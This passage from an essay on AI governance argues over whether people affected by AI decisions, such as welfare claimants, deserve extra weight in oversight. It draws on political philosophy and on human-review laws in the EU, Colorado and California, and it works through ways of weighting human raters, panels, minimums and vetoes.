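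Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whose work Angell and Huseby also discuss, reply that the case for equal votes assumes roughly equal stakes. This is reasonable for a general election but much less so for the rules of a particular benefits office. Many institutions already depart from that assumption. Fung and Gray cite parent–teacher associations, which are normally open to a school's parents and teachers but not to everyone in the neighbourhood.

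A law that allows or bans AI in public services affects everyone as a citizen, while the way a benefits office treats irregular income mostly affects claimants. Equal citizenship is therefore a stronger objection to giving some people's judgments extra weight in national laws about AI than in the oversight of a single system.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also give more weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. Angell and Huseby object that such people may not vote for policies that make society more just, or even for ones that help them. The proposal would also build one theory of justice into the voting system when citizens disagree about what justice is. If Angell and Huseby are right, claimants should have a bigger say over AI in welfare because it affects them more, not simply because they are poor. A wealthy defendant would have much the same claim to a say over a bail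 algorithm as a poor one with as much to lose.

Stakes are hard to measure, however. The strength of people's reactions in a survey is a poor guide, since claimants in Dong and colleagues' third experiment put slightly less weight on wrongful rejections than non-claimants did, although claimants had more to lose from them. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire, that avoids this problem. If a system harms people's important interests and they can't influence it, that is a reason to investigate, whatever the exact size of their stake.

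### What affected people know

Standpoint theory holds that people in a disadvantaged position may understand some things better because of that position. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, illustrates this with Blanche, a Black domestic worker and the heroine of a detective novel, who uncovers the murderous secrets of the rich white family that hires her. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there, and other domestic workers tell her about the family's money problems and feuds. She has also learned to read employers' characters quickly, because her living depends on it.

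People who deal with AI decision-makers may have similar advantages. Anyone with irregular work could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging. Patients know which of their symptoms were never recorded, and claimants know what happens to a household when a payment stops.

Wylie doesn't think disadvantage automatically gives people better knowledge. Disadvantage can also deprive them of the information and education they need to explain their situation. Factory workers may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them, but not why the company moved the factory to their town. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) adds that if marginalised people automatically knew better, it would be hard to explain why some of them believe ideologies that oppress them.

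The same limit applies to AI. A rejected applicant's judgment is most useful for assessing whether the decision took account of her circumstances and how much harm a mistake does. It is much less useful for finding out whether the system makes more mistakes about women than men, which requires an audit.

Affected people can also be wrong about how a system would treat them. In Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment, women avoided GPT-4o even though it favoured women. A sceptic might conclude that overseers should rely on measurements instead of asking people.

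But although an audit can count how many eligible people a system rejects and how many ineligible people it pays, it can't determine how many mistaken payments would be worth accepting to prevent one wrongful rejection. Advantaged people also have mistaken beliefs about AI, so such mistakes are a reason to inform everyone before asking for their judgments, not to discount one group's. Information may not change many minds, though, as Dargnies and colleagues found when they showed workers a hiring formula.

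How overseers ask people for their judgments also matters. Wylie distinguishes a social location, a person's position in society, from a standpoint, which people develop by thinking critically about how that position shapes what they and others know. A quick survey mostly captures views from a social location. To develop a standpoint, people may need time and discussion with others in a similar position.

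Still, social location can help even without political involvement. Wylie describes how women entering archaeology raised questions about gender that the field had neglected. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. A claimant who has never taken part in politics could likewise notice problems that an AI developer would miss.

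### Choices between bad options

A preference may also reflect a lack of good alternatives. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form in response to bad conditions. Jon Elster, who introduced the term, illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If women choose an algorithm because they have given up on fair treatment from managers, an employer that acts on their choice may buy software and do nothing about its managers' prejudice.

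The job-application experiments, however, don't look much like sour grapes. If most of the women had rejected human evaluation in general, the evaluator's sex should have made little difference, but it mattered in all three of Pethig and Kroenung's experiments. The results for red-light cameras are harder to interpret, because many Black respondents preferred the camera even to Black officers. Some may have given up on the police altogether, while others may just like cameras.

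Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational. In her account, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support that flourishing, and might change if the person examined it in better conditions. Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make about oppressed people's choices, and each has a parallel in the research on AI.

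A person's choice between the available options does not necessarily show what they want overall. A woman who chooses an algorithm over a man she expects to be biased might still prefer a fair human to the algorithm, and she might object to how it scores applicants.

Outsiders can also overlook a trade-off that someone has been forced to make. Khader's example is a woman who risks contracting HIV because she could lose income and be physically harmed if she refuses unprotected sex. She accepts the risk but does not prefer it. A Black driver who chooses a camera to avoid a police search may similarly accept the ticket without thinking that the fine or the camera's location is fair.

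The third mistake is to treat an unfamiliar way of living as a deprived one. Less educated parents preferred school counsellors to an algorithm, and their comments suggest that many of them valued personal knowledge of a child, which is reasonable. An official making this mistake might assume instead that they didn't understand the technology.

A reviewer of Khader's book asks why anyone should call a reasonable choice made in bad conditions an adaptive preference, when the problem is the conditions. The answer makes little practical difference to AI oversight, because either way overseers should take the choice seriously as evidence about the options on offer, and also ask people what they would choose if a fair human or a better AI were available. Khader similarly recommends that institutions work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives, instead of deciding for them.

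### What averages and raters leave out

The evidence that others predict affected people's views badly comes mainly from Dong and colleagues' welfare experiments. These are a narrow basis for a general claim, because non-claimants' errors were small and American claimants were little more accurate. Bad predictions are a reason to ask claimants directly, but they don't show that claimants' answers should count for more than other people's.

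Averaging everyone's answers creates a different problem, because it can hide a small group's objections. Suppose one person in ten claims benefits, and 70% of claimants but only 30% of other people object to an AI system. Across the whole public, 34% object, only four points more than if claimants had agreed with everyone else. An official who saw only the average would conclude that most people accept the system.

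Publishing results for each group would reveal the disagreement, as long as the survey included enough claimants. An official would still have to decide whose view should prevail.

The same problem arises when developers train language models. They often pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train it to give more answers like the ones the raters prefer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a developer can't avoid choosing between groups by aiming for "the values of humanity". People want conflicting things, and the values nearly everyone shares, such as justice and welfare, are too vague to guide an AI's decisions. The paper therefore treats the choice of values as a negotiation between groups.

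*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) shows how training can change whose interests a model puts first. It compared Meta's Llama before and after the training meant to align a model with human preferences. Each version responded to each scenario 50 times, ranking five groups with an interest in a business decision, including shareholders, customers and employees. A group got five points for coming first, four for second and so on, and the study rescaled the scores so that perfect balance would give each group 0.20.

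The original version favoured shareholders. Alignment training reversed the model's priorities but left it about as far from an equal balance as before. A company using the aligned version for staffing advice could get different recommendations from one using the original, although neither company had chosen whose interests came first. The test shows that a model can favour some groups over others without any affected group having had a say. It doesn't show which priorities are right, or that particular raters caused the change.

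### Who can speak for a group

Even if an affected group's judgments deserve extra weight, its members may disagree. A claimant on an oversight board could sincerely oppose an AI system that many other claimants would welcome.

Mansbridge (1999) gives a qualified yes to the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* She distinguishes two tasks of a representative body. In deliberation, members try to understand an issue, so the body should include every perspective that could add something useful. Her example is that left-handed people should have a voice in discussions about the design of surgical instruments. In aggregation, members settle a conflict of interests by voting, and each group should have influence in proportion to its numbers.

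This distinction answers part of the objection from equal citizenship. An oversight body could guarantee a small group of affected people a place in its discussions, even a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, without giving its members more than one vote each. This extra weight is based on what people know, so it would not satisfy Angell and Huseby, who want people's votes to reflect their stakes.

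Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups usually need several representatives in practice, although one person could in theory supply a group's perspective. Together, several representatives can develop ideas that go against conventional wisdom, and they may be more willing to voice an unpopular view. They can also sit on different committees, where members often settle the important details. Above all, they can disagree with one another, which shows others that the group has more than one opinion.

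Choosing representatives by race or sex has its own risks. It can suggest that all women share some essential quality, or that men could never understand women's interests. The most advantaged members of a group may also define its interests for everyone else. Mansbridge notes that white middle-class women did this in parts of the feminist movement. And voters may watch a representative less closely because they assume that someone like them will act on their behalf.

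Choosing people for their experience instead of their visible traits can reduce these risks. Mansbridge's original article counted shared experience as a form of representation, so that a former farmer can represent farmers. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, she points to later work that emphasises shared experience over visible characteristics. The research on AI supports this approach to some extent, since past discrimination predicted job seekers' reactions to algorithms better than sex or ethnicity did. Someone whom a welfare system has wrongly refused may have more to contribute to its oversight than someone who merely belongs to a group with a high refusal rate.

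Mansbridge thinks representatives who share a group's experience are most useful when the group distrusts those in power or has not yet worked out what its interests are. Both conditions often apply to AI. Black patients who distrust a hospital may speak more openly to someone who has been in their position. Few people have a settled view on how a language model should weigh evidence about their disability, because until recently they had no reason to think about it.

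She also suggests three tests for deciding which groups qualify: whether the selection process gives a group fewer representatives than chance would, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether more powerful groups have ever deliberately kept them out. A group that meets all three has a good case for guaranteed representation, but only until the barriers that excluded it are gone.

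## Ways to give affected groups a say in oversight

Laws mostly give people a say as individuals, by letting them refuse an AI decision or ask a human to review it. AI developers can also change whose ratings train a model, and institutions can ask a group of people to write the rules or to judge a system together.

### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without a human if they have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026) describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation can't always avoid the article by having a person make the final decision.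 In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the ban. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to agree its own. The existing article applies until both pass a new law.

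The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and public benefits, to design them so that a person can override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this job to trained people with the authority to do it. The act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not to a new decision by a human. These duties don't apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of an amendment to the act in June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

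From 1 January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 gives individuals more direct rights over decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). If AI materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the AI's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the AI's output (Holland & Knight, 2026). However, organisations only have to offer a review when it is "commercially reasonable", and the act gives people no new right to sue.

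Colorado's law replaced a broader one from 2024, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Humber and colleagues note that the new version dropped this duty and the requirements to assess a system's impact. The change therefore moved some of the work of finding bad decisions from companies to the people who receive them.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), the person reviewing a decision should, where feasible, be someone who didn't make it and doesn't work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, AI may not assist with the review, and the applicant must get an answer within 45 days. If the decision would cause a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing, the rules presume that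 a review is commercially reasonable.

One of the draft's examples shows the limits of this right. A shop's AI refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the AI worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold, so the refusal stands. This review doesn't help a customer who thinks the threshold itself is unfair.

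The department revised the draft in October, and the final version is due by January. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another twelve months before businesses have to comply.

California comes closest to letting people choose who decides. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by its privacy law must let people either opt out of AI for significant decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Exceptions include some hiring tools that only assess whether a candidate can do the job. The rules apply only where AI substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having a qualified person analyse the AI's output and make the decision.

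All of these rights let people move from AI to a human. None of them would help a woman who wants an algorithm to assess her because she expects a male manager to be biased, or a Black driver who would rather deal with a camera than with the police.

### When the reviewer may be biased

A human reviewer may not reassure someone who fears human bias. In the earlier studies of courts and healthcare, human involvement tended to reassure Black participants less than White ones. Several studies have tested whether human overseers correct an AI's discrimination or add their own.

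In some experiments, people reviewing an AI's advice copied it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with advice from an unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the AI's advice was poor.

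Professionals also seem to follow discriminatory AI recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024), 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

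*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that human overseers added bias in real cases. Kentucky gave judges a risk score for each defendant and recommended releasing lower-risk defendants without money bail. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same level of risk.

But overseers can also reduce an algorithm's disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. They considered each family's circumstances as a whole and adjusted for what they thought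 the algorithm got wrong. However, the smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right.

The staff in Allegheny County had information that the algorithm lacked, while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had only a few résumés and the AI's advice. This may be why the staff did better, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A review process can help every group and still treat them unequally. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group ask for a review. The reviewer corrects 60% of the men's cases but only 40% of the women's. That leaves 70 men and 80 women wrongly rejected. The review still helps the women, but it creates a gap between men and women that wasn't in the AI's decisions.

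An institution could look for such gaps by publishing how often reviewers overturn decisions for each group. Colorado's August draft requires organisations to record who conducted each review and what they decided, but not the applicant's race or sex. Reviewers could also work without seeing names, or two people could review each case separately. Letting applicants ask for a reviewer from their own group might reassure some of them, since Black respondents in Gaozhao and Wright's welfare experiment preferred Black reviewers. But an employer that assigned reviewers by race could break anti-discrimination law.

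People also need to know that AI was involved in a decision before they can ask for a review. Most of the people of colour whom Humber and colleagues interviewed had not known that AI was used in decisions about them, and had no way to appeal. The new notices in Colorado and California could help people find out when AI is involved.

The chance to challenge a decision may matter even to people who never use it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK descriptions of how the government handled tax, welfare or bail. Descriptions of efficient AI increased trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions emphasised a risk, such as having no clear way to challenge the AI, trust and the sense of control fell sharply. But in Dong and colleagues' UK experiment, the promise of an appeal had no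 significant effect on choices, so a right to challenge AI may not make people choose it.

### How ratings shape a model

Rights of review apply after an AI has made a decision. Human ratings influence how a language model behaves before anyone uses it. In a common method, the developer:

1. Has the model write two answers to the same question.
2. Asks raters which answer is better.
3. Trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters prefer.
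4. Adjusts the original model to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on this formula:

Chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.72. Suppose 100 people rate two answers to a question about how to treat a claimant's irregular income. The 80 who don't claim benefits all prefer answer A, and the 20 who do all prefer answer B. The scores that fit these ratings best put A ahead by 1.39, because the formula then gives an 80% chance of preferring A. The developer then trains the model towards A. Without information about who gave each rating, the reward model can't learn that the disagreement is between claimants and everyone else.

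If the developer counts each claimant's rating four times, both sides have a weight of 80 and the answers get the same score. Someone has to choose how much each rating counts, even if the choice is to count everyone's once.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) presents a system that lets its designer choose explicitly whose judgments it follows. The system first learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The designer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are Black women. The system picks raters who fit the description, predicts each one's judgment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can also show how the verdict would change with a different jury.

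Gordon and colleagues tested this on the detection of toxic online comments, where the people most often harassed may notice things that others miss. When practitioners chose their own juries, they picked diverse ones, and this changed 14% of the classifications. The test shows that the choice of raters affects the results, but not that the new classifications were better. The system also only predicts what jurors would think of a new comment, without showing it to them, and its predictions may be poor for groups with few raters in the data.

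### How much groups of raters disagree

PRISM, a dataset published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, links ratings of AI answers to detailed information about the raters. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Who took part affected both the topics of conversation and which models ranked highest. A developer that recruits raters from only one country could therefore prefer a different model than it would with raters from many countries.

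Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured differences between groups more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. When raters disagreed, training that kept all the ratings reduced toxic answers by about 53% more than training on the majority's view.

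But someone's demographic group is a poor guide to how they will rate an answer. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would judge texts, using information such as their age and sex. Training improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular raters, and they learned little about how demographic groups differ. A jury that is half women may therefore not capture what women think, especially if it is small. Choosing raters by relevant experience might work better, as the previous section suggested for members of an oversight body.

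Giving raters extra weight also helps little if they dislike all the answers on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. For example, if both answers tell a claimant to submit the same form, claimants can't use their ratings to say that the form is the problem.

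### Public rules and panels of affected people

In other projects, people write the rules themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI should behave. The sample was broadly representative in age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements online and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a written "constitution" and trained a model to follow it.

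About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics, including disability. Based on this research, Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

However, the method favoured consensus. The software sorted participants into two groups based on how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that were popular in both. This excluded a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Each group could in effect block the other's proposals, but marginalised people could do this only if they dominated one of the groups. Public rule-writing can therefore produce a fairer model without giving affected groups any extra influence.

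Panels can give more seats to people with a direct interest. *WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) describes an algorithm, designed with a food charity in Pittsburgh, that decides where donated food should go. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that receive food each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the algorithm combined the models' votes. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight to the charity's staff. This shows that people with a stake don't always want the most influence for themselves. In tests on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further.

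Officials can consult affected groups and still reject their advice. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Smart Check, a system the city developed to flag welfare applications for investigation. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit claimants and their advocates. The council opposed the system, but the city piloted it in 2023. Before the pilot, developers had corrected a bias against non-Dutch applicants. During the pilot, the system wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

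The city went ahead with the pilot despite the council's opposition, then stopped it because of the test results. The council did not specifically predict this failure, but a claimant who was wrongly investigated might reasonably ask why the city consulted the council if it could proceed regardless.

### How weights, minimums and vetoes change a decision

The rule for combining opinions can matter a lot. Suppose a benefits agency asks people who should decide claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants, who make up 20% of the population, average 40, and everyone else averages 46. The agency will use AI if the overall score is above 44, because it thinks faster decisions justify overriding a slight preference for humans.

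| Rule | Calculation | Use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 46 = 44.8 | Yes |
| Each group counts equally | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 46 = 43 | No |
| Each person counts equally, but every group must reach 42 | 44.8 overall, claimants at 40 | No |
| Each person counts equally, but every group must reach 38 | 44.8 overall, claimants at 40 | Yes |
| Each person counts equally, but claimants can veto | 44.8 overall, then a vote by claimants | Depends on the vote |

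The opinions are the same in every row. Giving the groups equal weight makes each claimant's answer count four times as much as anyone else's, but a much smaller increase would change the decision. If each claimant's answer counted twice, claimants would have a third of the total weight and the score would be exactly 44, which is no longer above the threshold.

A separate minimum protects claimants however small their share of the population. With weights, a group of 2% would need a very large multiplier to affect the result. But someone still has to set the minimum, and in the table, choosing 38 or 42 changes the outcome.

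A veto leaves the decision to claimants or their representatives. They could reject the system even if claimants' average answer were 60, for example because it treats disabled claimants badly. They could also use the veto to bargain, accepting the system at an average of 40 in return for a better appeals process. However, a small panel might not represent claimants well, and a veto can only keep things as they are. That suits claimants who prefer public servants, but it doesn't help people who want AI because they distrust the current officials. A veto held by another group could even hurt them.

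Survey error is also a problem for any rule with a sharp cut-off. Individual answers in Dong and colleagues' UK experiment had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, the average from a survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a score of 44.8 could easily come from a population whose true average is below 44. For the 200 claimants in such a survey, the standard error would be about 2 points. An agency that wants to apply a minimum should therefore survey extra claimants and not treat a result just above or below the minimum as decisive.

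### Which method suits which question

The previous section separated the questions of who should decide, what standard they should follow and whether a particular decision was acceptable. The methods above differ in which of these questions they answer.

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who should decide my case? | An individual choice between AI and a human | The institution has to run both processes |
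| Who should decide everyone's cases? | A survey with a minimum for each group, or a veto | A veto can only block change |
| What standard should the decision-maker follow? | Public rule-writing, a panel of affected people or weighted ratings | Someone has to choose the participants or weights |
| Was this decision acceptable? | Review by an independent human | The reviewer may be biased, and many people never ask |

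Letting people choose between an AI and a human decision-maker would suit people with either preference, including claimants who want a public servant and women who want to avoid a male manager. This works only if the institution doesn't penalise either choice, for instance by making people who choose a human wait for months. Employers might also draw conclusions about candidates from their choice.

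A panel has an advantage over ratings for setting standards, because its members can reject the options they are given and suggest others. Ratings are more useful for applying a standard to thousands of cases, which a panel wouldn't have time to discuss. An agency could ask a panel of claimants to write guidance on irregular income, then use ratings from a larger group of claimants to check whether a language model follows it.

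Individual review reaches only the people who complain, so panel members could also read a random sample of decisions each month, with names removed, and ask about any that look wrong. Such a panel might have caught Robodebt's income averaging early.
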